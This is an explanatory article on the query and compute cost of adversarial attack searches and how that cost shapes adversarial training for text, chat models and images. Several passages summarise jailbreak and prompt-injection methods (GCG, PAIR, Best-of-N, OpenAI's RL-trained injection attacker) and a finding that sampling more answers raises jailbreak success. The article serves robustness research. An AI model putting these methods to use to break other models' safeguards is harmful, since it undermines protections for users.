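# The run-time cost of adversarial attack searches and the role of query budgets in adversarial training

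## Adversarial training and the attack search inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack program alters inputs until the model gets them wrong, and the developer then trains the model on the altered inputs, paired with the correct answers. The alteration can be as small as one word. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labels the film-review sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence. The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input altered within set limits so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output.

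Longer reviews may need several word changes to fool a classifier. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which "terrible" was replaced with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier went from 78% confident that the review was negative to 60% confident that it was positive. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 reviews that had fooled the classifier in this way, and 92.3% of their answers matched the sentiment of the original reviews.

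Nothing shows in advance that "spotless" will work, so the attack finds it by trying candidates on the target model (the model under attack). Each candidate run through that model counts as one query. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, say that a single adversarial example can take up to tens of thousands of queries, depending on the search, and argue that needing so many has held back adversarial training on text.

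### The training objective

Training a model means adjusting its weights, written θ, so that a loss L becomes small. The loss measures how far the model's output for an input x lies from the correct label y. Adversarial training adds a second loss, measured at the worst altered version of the same input. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of

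L(θ, x, y) + α · max L(θ, x′, y), with the maximum over all x′ in S(x).

S(x) is the search space, the set of all altered versions of x that the attack may consider, and α sets how much the altered inputs count. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained image classifiers on an equal mix of the two losses, and Yoo and Qi also weighted them equally for text. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the clean term, which leaves a minimum over a maximum. In their interpretation, now the usual one, solving the inner maximum means attacking a fixed model, and solving the outer minimum means training a robust one.

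In practice, developers replace the maximum in the formula with the result of a search. The loss at the altered input that the search returns can be lower than the true maximum, so a low adversarial loss during training shows only that this particular search failed. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that an earlier team, training against character-level changes, could run only a fast heuristic attack in the training loop, and a search that used more computation at test time still fooled the resulting models. Many text attacks also stop at the first altered text that flips the label instead of looking for the one with the highest loss.

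Jia and colleagues avoided the search by training on an upper bound for the inner maximum, which they could compute without trying any altered texts. Their best model on film reviews kept 75% accuracy under attack, where normally trained models fell below 10%. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 89% to 81%, and each new type of network layer needs its own bounding formula. Most work on adversarial training still uses searches, and the computation they require has been a problem from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the first experiments of this kind, on images, were impractical because each training step included its own slow optimisation.

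### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide a text attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes (the "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search algorithm. Two well-known attacks on film reviews show this division. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, TextFooler, which found the "Spotless" example. The other is the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which breeds altered texts over several generations.

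| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The classifier's label changes | The classifier outputs a chosen wrong label |
| Allowed changes | Swap a word for one of up to 50 close synonyms | Swap a word for one of up to 8 close synonyms |
| Constraints | Same part of speech; high similarity between old and new sentence; no swapping of words such as "the" | New word fits its context according to a language model; at most 20% of a review's words change |
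| Search algorithm | Rank words by importance, then replace them one by one from the top | Keep 60 altered texts, then combine and alter the most promising for up to 20 generations |

Training on an altered text with its old label makes sense only if that label is still right. The constraints help keep it right, since lists of synonyms include poor substitutes. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaces "expressive" with "affective" in the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive". Without the sentence-similarity check, it uses "diction", which makes no sense there. Removing the check also makes the attack look stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%.

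The allowed changes and the constraints together define the search space, and the search algorithm only decides which member of that space to try next. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attack may make on one example. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) treats the search space, search algorithm and query budget separately because changing any one of them can raise the attack success rate, the share of attacked examples on which the attack succeeds.

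### Why text needs a heuristic search

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T substitutes. The attack can keep each word or replace it with one of its substitutes, so there are (T + 1)ᵂ possible texts, or (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 excluding the original. The short film reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked average 20 words. With ten substitutes per word, a 20-word review has 11²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 21 million years. Doubling the length to 40 words roughly squares the count, to about 4.5 × 10⁴¹.

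Constraints shrink the space of possible attacks, but it remains far too large to search exhaustively. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, and nearly half the words in their 50,000-word vocabulary had none. Even so, full-length IMDB film reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted alterations and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination of substitutions is NP-hard. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and one is unlikely to exist. They also proved a guarantee for greedy search when substitutions have diminishing returns, meaning that a given change helps less the more changes the text already contains. In that case, repeatedly making the most damaging single change reaches at least 1 − 1/e,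 or about 63%, of the best achievable score.

Lei and colleagues proved that diminishing returns hold for two simplified kinds of neural network, but larger models can violate this condition. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives a counterexample from an attack on BERT with film reviews. Adding one change to a small set of changes raised the attack's score by 0.0024, while adding it to a larger set that included the small one raised the score by 0.0281. Some substitutions are evidently more effective in combination, and a search that commits to one word at a time may miss them.

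The remaining option is heuristic search, which tests a tiny part of the space and cannot guarantee that it has found the best text, or that no adversarial example exists when it fails. Greedy searches, beam searches (which keep several partial solutions at once) and population-based methods such as the genetic attack are all heuristic, and their query counts differ by orders of magnitude. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still describes exhaustive search over word positions as computationally impractical and good attacks on a low query budget as an open challenge.

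### Black-box and white-box access

How well a search can choose its candidates depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients. One forward and one backward pass produce the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the input would raise the loss. A black-box attack has only the model's outputs. In the version Jin and colleagues study, the attacker submits a text and receives the predicted label with confidence scores. Guo and colleagues work in the more restrictive "hard-label" setting, where the attacker receives only the label.

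A developer running adversarial training owns the weights and can therefore compute gradients. For images, restricting the attack to queries would be a needless handicap, because pixel values vary almost continuously and the gradient points directly to a more damaging image. Gradients are less useful for text because words are discrete. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, its word vector, and gradients with respect to these vectors exist, but a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Lei and colleagues partly attribute the poor performance of purely gradient-based text attacks to the fact that a gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a vector, while the vectors of two synonyms may be far apart.

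Gradients are still useful for choosing which words to attack. Jin and colleagues call this choice trivial for anyone who can inspect the gradients. Without them, TextFooler has to delete each word in turn and query the model to see how far its confidence drops. An attack inside a training loop has access to the gradients, so it can use them to rank the words and use queries to test the substitutes. Other training methods skip the search over texts by altering the word vectors directly, but the model then trains on inputs that no attacker could type.

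Language models that act as agents present a further obstacle, because the model may be one component among several and gradients do not pass through a web page, an email server or a tool call. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI defends a browser agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in content that the agent processes. Although OpenAI has white-box access to the agent's model, it trained a second language model to write the injections. This attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, receives a record of what the agent would have done, and revises the candidate several times before choosing a final version. An attack may succeed only after the agent has taken tens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI chose reinforcement learning (training by reward) partly because it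 can handle these delayed, all-or-nothing outcomes.

Another of OpenAI's reasons was realism. People who attack a deployed system write text, watch what happens and try again, and an attacker trained by trial and error works in much the same way. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker also received the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning is an output of the model, so the search is still black-box in the sense used here. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the same procedure on a larger scale. An attacking model sends prompts and observes responses, and OpenAI used its attacks in the adversarial training of GPT‑5.6.

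### Searching once and searching throughout training

Most published figures on attacks come from one-off evaluations, in which a researcher runs one search on each of about 1,000 test examples against a finished model. Jin and colleagues did this, as did Yoo, Morris and colleagues for two of their three datasets. Even a slow search is bearable at this scale. Jia and colleagues waited over three hours for the genetic attack to finish on 1,000 film reviews, which was feasible because they needed the result only once.

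Adversarial training requires many attack searches. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, and on 550,000 sentence pairs for SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. To save time, they attacked only enough examples in each epoch (one pass through the training data) to produce adversarial examples equal to 20% of the dataset. Over three such epochs, this still required 12,000 successful searches for IMDB and 330,000 for SNLI, in addition to the failed searches. Jia and colleagues called running a search at every training step "prohibitively slow" and left adversarial training out of their comparison. Searches also tend to get longer as the model becomes more robust, because a search ends early when it finds an adversarial example and runs to its limit when it does not.

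One way to reduce computation is to search once, before training, and reuse the results. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples, added them to the 25,000 reviews in their training set, and trained a new model. It classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no more robust to a new attack. The added examples made up less than 4% of the expanded training set, which may partly explain the failure. Jin and colleagues saw a modest benefit from a similar procedure, which raised BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

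Stored adversarial examples become outdated as training changes the model, because they exploit the mistakes of an earlier version. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled a normally trained BERT on IMDB reviews, and an adversarially trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But a new TextFooler search against the adversarially trained model still succeeded on 66% of the reviews it attacked, compared with 85% for the normal model. The old examples therefore made the model look much more robust to TextFooler than it was.

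For this reason, adversarial training normally repeats the search against the current weights. Image classifiers can get new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of inputs used for one weight update. Yoo and Qi found this impractical for text, partly because the attack's language models take up memory that training needs, so they search before each epoch instead. The library of Morris and colleagues also regenerates its examples periodically. In their test on a small sentiment classifier, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2% to 30% after 20 epochs of training against that attack, while accuracy on clean text fell from 77% to 62%. Some of this drop may occur because their procedure replaces the clean texts with altered ones, whereas Yoo and Qi mix the two.

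A developer who wants to train this way has to decide which search is fast enough to run inside the training loop. Yoo, Morris and colleagues suggest that a faster algorithm may be preferable for training even if it succeeds less often. Choosing a search requires a fair comparison, which published success rates often do not provide. For instance, when Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack, the two attacks had different constraints and made very different numbers of queries.

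## What one attack search costs in queries, computation and time

A developer who attacks part of the training set before each epoch adds roughly this much time to the epoch:

search time = examples attacked × queries per example × time per query + time spent on other models

Suppose the developer attacks 5,000 film reviews, each search makes 200 queries, and each query takes 10 milliseconds. The target model then runs for 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, before the epoch's training can begin. If each search makes 2,000 queries instead, the wait is about 28 hours.

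The number of examples attacked is the easiest factor to reduce. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to classify text and attacked only 200 new texts per round of adversarial training. They added the results to a pool of attacked texts from earlier rounds, then drew each round's 1,000 training examples from this pool and from clean data. However, the older texts in the pool may be outdated.

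### Models that run beside the target

The last term in the formula can be large. TextFooler and similar attacks check sentence similarity with a separate neural network called a sentence encoder. Yoo and Qi report that TextFooler's encoder can take up to 9 GB of GPU memory, so the target model has to process fewer texts at once.

Attacks on chat models often need an attacker model to write the prompts and a judge model to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, counted every call made by an automated attack that tried to get harmful answers from ten chat models, with 100 requests per model. Only 32% of the 97,501 calls went to the target models. Against Mistral Large 3, the easiest target, the attack succeeded on all 100 requests with 115 target queries, but it also made 663 calls to the attacker, which writes several opening prompts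 for each request.

The judge may also be larger than the target. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 8 billion parameters to check every answer, even when the target had only 0.5 billion. In that case, the judge needed about sixteen times as much computation per token (a word or piece of a word) as the target.

### From queries to computation

Researchers often measure computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives a simple estimate:

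forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 300 tokens, one forward pass takes 2 × 8 billion × 300 = 4.8 × 10¹² FLOPs. A search that makes 240 such queries uses about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

Training on the same text once takes one forward and one backward pass, or 1.44 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The 240-query search therefore uses as much computation as training on that text 80 times. The search can account for most of the computation in adversarial training, even though each query uses less than a training step.

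Query counts don't account for text length. IMDB reviews average 215 words and the short film reviews 20, so one query on an IMDB review takes roughly ten times as much computation. A longer review also has more words to replace, which usually means more queries. For chat models, the length of the answer matters too, because a model that writes a 256-token answer has to process those tokens in addition to the prompt, while a classifier only reads the prompt and outputs a label.

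Papers also differ in what they count. Suppose an attack runs one text through the model and computes a gradient. This is one query if we count inputs. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) counts forward and backward passes, so it would record two. The same operation uses as many FLOPs as three forward passes.

The differences can be much larger when a paper counts attack steps. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack on language models, appends a short string of tokens to a prompt and improves it one token at a time. At each step it uses a gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs a batch of candidates through the model and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG and two black-box attacks the same budget of ten steps on each of 200 requests, but each GCG step included forward passes for 128 candidates. A GCG run took 3 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 0.5 to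 1 for the other attacks. Computing the gradient accounted for little of this time, and varying the estimate of how much computation it needed changed the total for large models by about 1%.

### Dividing computation between searching and sampling

Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An attacker can use computation to improve the prompt or to sample more answers to the current one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how best to divide a fixed budget between the two.

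The researchers ran five attacks against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and saved the prompt after every step. They then sampled many answers to each saved prompt, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (harmless) to 1. An attack succeeded if at least one answer scored above 0.5. From the stored answers, the researchers could work out how any division of the budget between attack steps and sampled answers would have performed.

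The steps varied greatly in cost. These are the average costs against Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | What happens in one step | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the prompt | 9.7 × 10¹³ |
| BEAST | A beam search adds tokens to the prompt | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| GCG | A gradient shortlists token swaps, and the attack tests 512 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
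| REINFORCE-GCG | GCG, with a judge's scores of sampled answers as feedback | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm breeds prompts, with a model rewriting them | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Sampling one 256-token answer took 3.8 × 10¹² FLOPs, so a single GCG step used as much computation as sampling 87 answers. Yet the usual practice is to run GCG for hundreds of steps and then sample one answer, and that answer accounts for less than 0.01% of the total computation.

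Beyer and colleagues found that this division wastes most of the budget. Sampling 100 to 200 answers and running far fewer optimisation steps matched the usual results with the least computation, reducing it by a factor of up to 100. At equal computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Results were similar whether the samples were taken at the end, in a late block or evenly throughout the attack.

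In their tests of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 37% of requests after 250 steps and one answer, using about 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per request. After five steps and 50 answers, it succeeded on 46% using about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or about one forty-fifth of the computation. With 50 answers after the full 250 steps, it succeeded on 79% and used only 0.2% more computation than with one answer.

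One reason is that optimisation helped less than the amount of computation it used would suggest. Of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. Even GCG mainly made the model refuse less often. Once the model had stopped refusing, further steps hardly changed how harmful its answers were.

More samples also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 answers that the judge had labeled harmful. They agreed with the label on 59% of the answers from standard single-answer attacks, and on 54% where only one of many sampled answers had been labeled harmful. After the researchers corrected for these errors, sampling kept most of its advantage because successful runs usually contained several harmful answers.

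The result has two limits for adversarial training. Repeated sampling cannot help against an ordinary text classifier, which always gives the same output for the same text. Beyer and colleagues also did not test whether a prompt that causes one harmful answer in 50 is as useful for training as one that works reliably, because they attacked finished models. However, the study shows that the part of a search that uses the most resources may contribute little to its success, which a developer can check before putting the search in a training loop.

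### Rounds and total queries

Using fewer FLOPs does not always save time. A chat model generates its answer one token at a time, so a 256-token answer takes 256 passes in sequence, and each pass does little arithmetic but must read all the model's weights from memory. A GCG step, by contrast, can test hundreds of candidates in parallel. Beyer and colleagues note that reducing clock time as much as FLOPs would require generating many answers at once and using other techniques to speed up text generation.

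The same issue arises for any search. Some queries depend on the results of earlier ones, as when a greedy search has to choose its first word before it can test the second. Others are independent, such as 50 possible substitutes for the same word. The attack can put independent queries into one batch and run them together. The time a search takes therefore depends mainly on how many rounds must follow one another:

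time per search ≈ number of rounds × time per round

If a search makes 240 queries that take 10 milliseconds each, running them one after another takes 2.4 seconds. If the search can group them into 30 rounds of eight, and the hardware can process eight texts as quickly as one, they take 0.3 seconds, with the same number of FLOPs.

A batch of eight texts takes about as long as one text if a single text leaves most of the hardware idle. A 20-word review run through a model the size of BERT uses only a small fraction of a modern GPU, so processing seven more alongside it adds almost no time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one 300-token text can keep a GPU busy, and a batch of eight then takes much longer unless the developer spreads it over several GPUs.

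Searches differ widely in how they divide their queries into rounds. HydraText, the evolutionary attack from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, makes three variants of an existing candidate in each generation and tests all three before starting the next. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a smaller beam search that keeps 8 candidates and tries 8 variants of each, and a larger one that keeps 16 candidates and tries 16 variants of each. The Best-of-N attack can run all its queries at once, because it tries thousands of random changes to a request without using the answers to choose later ones.

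| Search | Rounds in sequence, at most | Queries per round | Total queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| HydraText | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Smaller beam search | 128 | 64 | 8,192 |
| GCG, as run by Beyer and colleagues | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| Larger beam search | 512 | 256 | 131,072 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

HydraText makes the fewest queries in the table but runs the most rounds. If every round took equally long, a full HydraText search would take eight times as long as a full GCG search, despite making less than a twentieth of the queries. The larger beam search makes 16 times as many queries as the smaller one in four times as many rounds.

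In adversarial training, a developer can also fill a batch by combining candidates from several searches, because searches on different training examples do not depend on each other. For example, a developer can run HydraText on 100 reviews at once and send 300 candidates to the model in every round. Yoo and Qi similarly divide the examples among several GPUs when available. Combining searches works best when the developer attacks a large set of examples before an epoch. A developer who attacks each mini-batch separately has only a few dozen searches to combine, and the next weight update has to wait for the slowest search to finish.

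### Caching and early stopping

Searches often return to a text they have already tried, for instance by changing a word and later changing it back. HydraText stores every text it has tested with the model's output, and queries the model only for new texts. In adversarial training, these stored outputs become invalid as soon as the model's weights change. Results that do not depend on the target model can be reused throughout training. Yoo and Qi, for example, compute each word's closest synonyms once, before the attacks begin. Similarity scores between two sentences can also be reused.

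Attacks on language models can also save computation by reusing earlier results. The model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so the attack can store them in a key-value cache. If two prompts share their first 200 tokens, the model needs to process those tokens only once. Attacks that change the end of a prompt therefore need less computation than attacks that change its beginning. Howe and colleagues tested GCG in both positions, and the version at the beginning needed so much more computation that they ran it with only one random seed, although they used at least three for their main classification experiments.

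The simplest way to shorten a search is to stop at the first success. A search that has a budget of 2,000 queries and finds an adversarial example after 150 can skip the remaining 1,850. Checking for success takes no extra model call when the target is a classifier, since every query already returns a label, but it usually requires a call to the judge when the target is a chat model.

Early stopping saves fewer queries when the search sends them in large batches. If the first query succeeds, a search that tests eight candidates per round wastes at most seven queries, while one that sends all 10,000 at once wastes nearly all of them. A developer with idle GPUs may accept the waste to finish sooner, but one who pays for each query would do better with smaller rounds.

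Some attacks keep searching after their first success to find a better adversarial example. HydraText, for example, looks for a version that changes fewer words or stays closer to the original meaning. It stops only when it has tried every one-word change to its best solution or reached its generation limit. For training, the extra searching may be worthwhile if the first success is a clumsy text whose label is no longer certain.

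### Why failed searches cost the most

A failed search gains nothing from early stopping and produces no adversarial example, so the cost per adversarial example has to include the failures. If a share p of searches succeed, there are (1 − p)/p failures for each success, and the average cost is

cost per adversarial example = cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p)/p

For example, suppose a successful search takes 240 queries and a failed one takes 2,000:

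| Success rate | Failures per success | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.18 | 593 |
| 66% | 0.52 | 1,270 |
| 20% | 4 | 8,240 |
| 5% | 19 | 38,240 |

Failed searches account for more than half of the queries at a success rate of 85%, and for over 99% at a success rate of 5%. The real increase is likely to be steeper, because successful searches also tend to take longer against a more robust model.

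Adversarial training is meant to lower the attack's success rate, so when it works, each successful attack takes more computation to find. Howe and colleagues attacked a spam classifier with a fixed amount of computation per email. The attack succeeded on 50% of emails before adversarial training and on fewer than 10% after a small amount of it, so failures per success rose from one to more than nine. But for every model size they studied, when the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation.

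The number of queries also varies between ordinary models. In the HydraText experiments, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2,606 queries per news text against a simple convolutional network and succeeded on 57% of the texts. Against BERT, it averaged 4,326 queries and succeeded on 35%, so the number of queries per adversarial example rose from about 4,600 to about 12,400.

Young's figures show a much wider range among chat models. Mistral Large 3 took about nine calls per successful attack, including calls to the attacker and judge, while GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 314. The attack made fewer calls in total against Kimi K2 Thinking than against Cogito 2.1 (8,658 versus 10,325), even though it succeeded on only 42% of requests with Kimi and 96% with Cogito. This is likely because the attack drops lines of conversation that score poorly, so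 the search ends sooner when a model refuses firmly from the start.

Yoo and Qi's procedure runs more searches as the attack success rate falls, because it needs 4,000 successful attacks per epoch on IMDB. This takes about 4,700 searches at a success rate of 85% and about 6,100 at 66%. At 20%, it takes all 20,000 reviews in the training set. Below 20%, the procedure runs out of reviews and the epoch begins with fewer adversarial examples than planned. Howe and colleagues instead fix the number of searches, which prevents this growth, although each search can still become longer.

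A developer can also shorten each search by lowering the query budget, but some searches that would have succeeded late then fail, which can make test results misleading. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adversarial training seemed to reduce attack success much more when measured with the smaller beam search than with the larger one. In a training loop, a budget that was sufficient for the original model may similarly become too small to find the mistakes that remain.

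Searches with larger budgets do not always find more adversarial examples. *RobustBlack* (2024) quadrupled the budgets of two black-box attacks on a robust image classifier, but the attacks still succeeded on only 2.6% and 5.2% of attempts, compared with 81% and 90% against an ordinary classifier of the same design. At the robust classifier's rates, a developer would need about 39 searches for each success with the first attack and 19 with the second, and nearly all of the additional computation would go into searches that still fail.

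## Why gradient attacks make adversarial training affordable for images

Most of this computation is unnecessary when the inputs are images and the developer can compute gradients, because a few gradient steps can replace thousands of queries.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). A colour image stores three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and the attack may change every value by at most a limit ε. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. PGD works as follows:

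1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value.
2. Run the altered image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step a, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a value has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.

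In symbols, each step replaces the altered image x′ with

clip(x′ + a · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and "clip" is the projection.

Suppose an attack may change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. If the pixel starts at 117 and its gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 move it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the attack sets it to 128, where it stays.

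The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. This would find the worst allowed image if the gradient were the same everywhere within the limit. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so PGD recomputes it after each small step.

PGD needs few steps because the loss levels off quickly. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses were close together. They used seven steps of size 2 to train on CIFAR-10. They saw no benefit in running PGD several times per image, since the next epoch would bring a new random start.

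### What K steps cost

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update then takes one more of each. This gives a simple rule:

cost of adversarial training ≈ (K + 1) × cost of normal training

Training against seven steps therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as normal training, and training against ten steps takes about 11 times as much. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions a team that trained against 30 steps on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their training took about 31 times as much computation as normal training and used 128 GPUs.

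The measured increase can be a little smaller. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, normal training took 780 minutes and training against seven-step PGD took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. This is probably partly because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights.

PGD takes K steps whether or not the predicted label changes, so unlike a text search, it does not take longer as the model becomes more robust. Even when the attack fails to change the prediction, the developer trains on the altered image, which usually has a higher loss than the original. The limit ε keeps the changes small enough that the original label stays correct, so the developer needs no second model to check the results.

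### Black-box attacks in the same loop

Without gradients, an attack has to use trial and error to find how to change the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES). NES adds a random noise pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and queries the model on both. The difference between the two outputs shows whether to move towards the pattern or away from it. Averaging over many patterns gives a rough gradient, which the attack uses for one PGD step. Making an ImageNet classifier output a chosen wrong class took a median of 11,550 queries, or 2.7 million when the attack could see only the predicted label.

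*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each as strong as the limit allows. It then recolours a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer. The squares get smaller during the search. The budget was 10,000 queries per image, but successful attacks on three normally trained ImageNet classifiers averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries. On the third classifier the median was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

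Square Attack might be fast enough for training at 73 queries per image. A query needs no backward pass, so three queries take about as long as one PGD step. The 73 queries would therefore take as long as 24 PGD steps, and training would take about 25 times as long as normal, compared with 8 times for seven-step PGD.

However, adversarial training soon produces a model that is much harder to fool. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) tested several attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 20,000 queries. Its own attack shifts large blocks of pixels up or down by the maximum allowed amount, keeps the changes that help, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones. The published averages cover only successful searches, so the last column below adds the failed ones, assuming they use the whole budget.

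| Attack | Success rate | Average per success | Average per image, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.2% | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 queries | about 14,900 queries |
| Block search | 48.0% | 1,261 queries | about 11,000 queries |

The block search succeeds slightly more often than PGD, but its 11,000 queries take as much computation as about 3,670 forward and backward passes. Using it in training would make each epoch take about 3,670 times as long as normal. Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes to train a similar network normally. At that rate, adversarial training with the block search would take over five years, whereas their adversarial training with seven-step PGD took less than four days. The early epochs would be faster than this estimate suggests, because the model would still be easy to fool.

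A developer could lower the budget to 356 queries. Half of the successful block searches needed no more than that, so the search would still find adversarial examples for about 24% of the images. Training would then take up to 120 times as much computation as normal, which is still 15 times as much as training with seven-step PGD.

Black-box attacks remain useful for testing because PGD can fail to find adversarial examples when a model's gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit classifier on a type of change it had not seen in training. Its accuracy appeared to be 36.0% after 100 runs of PGD per image, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

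Newer attacks are still hard to use in adversarial training. *STROKE* (2026) uses search budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average of 2.19 queries per image against a CIFAR-100 classifier, compared with 173 and 207 for two earlier attacks. But its attack relies on a separate generator that the attacker has to train first. The target model changes with every update during adversarial training, so the generator might need repeated retraining.

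### Three ways to make training cheaper

Eight times the normal computation is far less than 3,670 times, but it was still too much for most research groups to run adversarial training on ImageNet in 2019. Several teams then looked for ways to avoid the extra passes.

Normal training already runs a backward pass to compute gradients for the weights. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the same pass can also compute gradients for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses both sets of gradients to update the weights and the altered images together. Each pass allows only one attack step, so the method trains on each mini-batch m times in a row and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, almost exactly as long as normal training. The model kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8%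 for the model trained against seven-step PGD.

The results on ImageNet were less favourable. With ε = 4, free training took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack. Training against two PGD steps took 10,435 minutes but reached 36.4%, with clean accuracy about four points higher. Repeating each mini-batch too often reduces clean accuracy, which limits how far a developer can increase m.

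*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed because models trained against it failed under PGD. Its version of the attack starts from a random point within the perturbation limit ε and takes one step of size 1.25ε. Each weight update needs two forward and two backward passes, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as in normal training.

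They also used two general ways to speed up training: lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table shows how long each kind of adversarial training took, with these methods, to reach 45% accuracy against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
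| Single step | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

The times per epoch are close to the predicted ratio of 8 to 1 to 2. Free training has the shortest epochs but needs so many that it takes as long as PGD in total.

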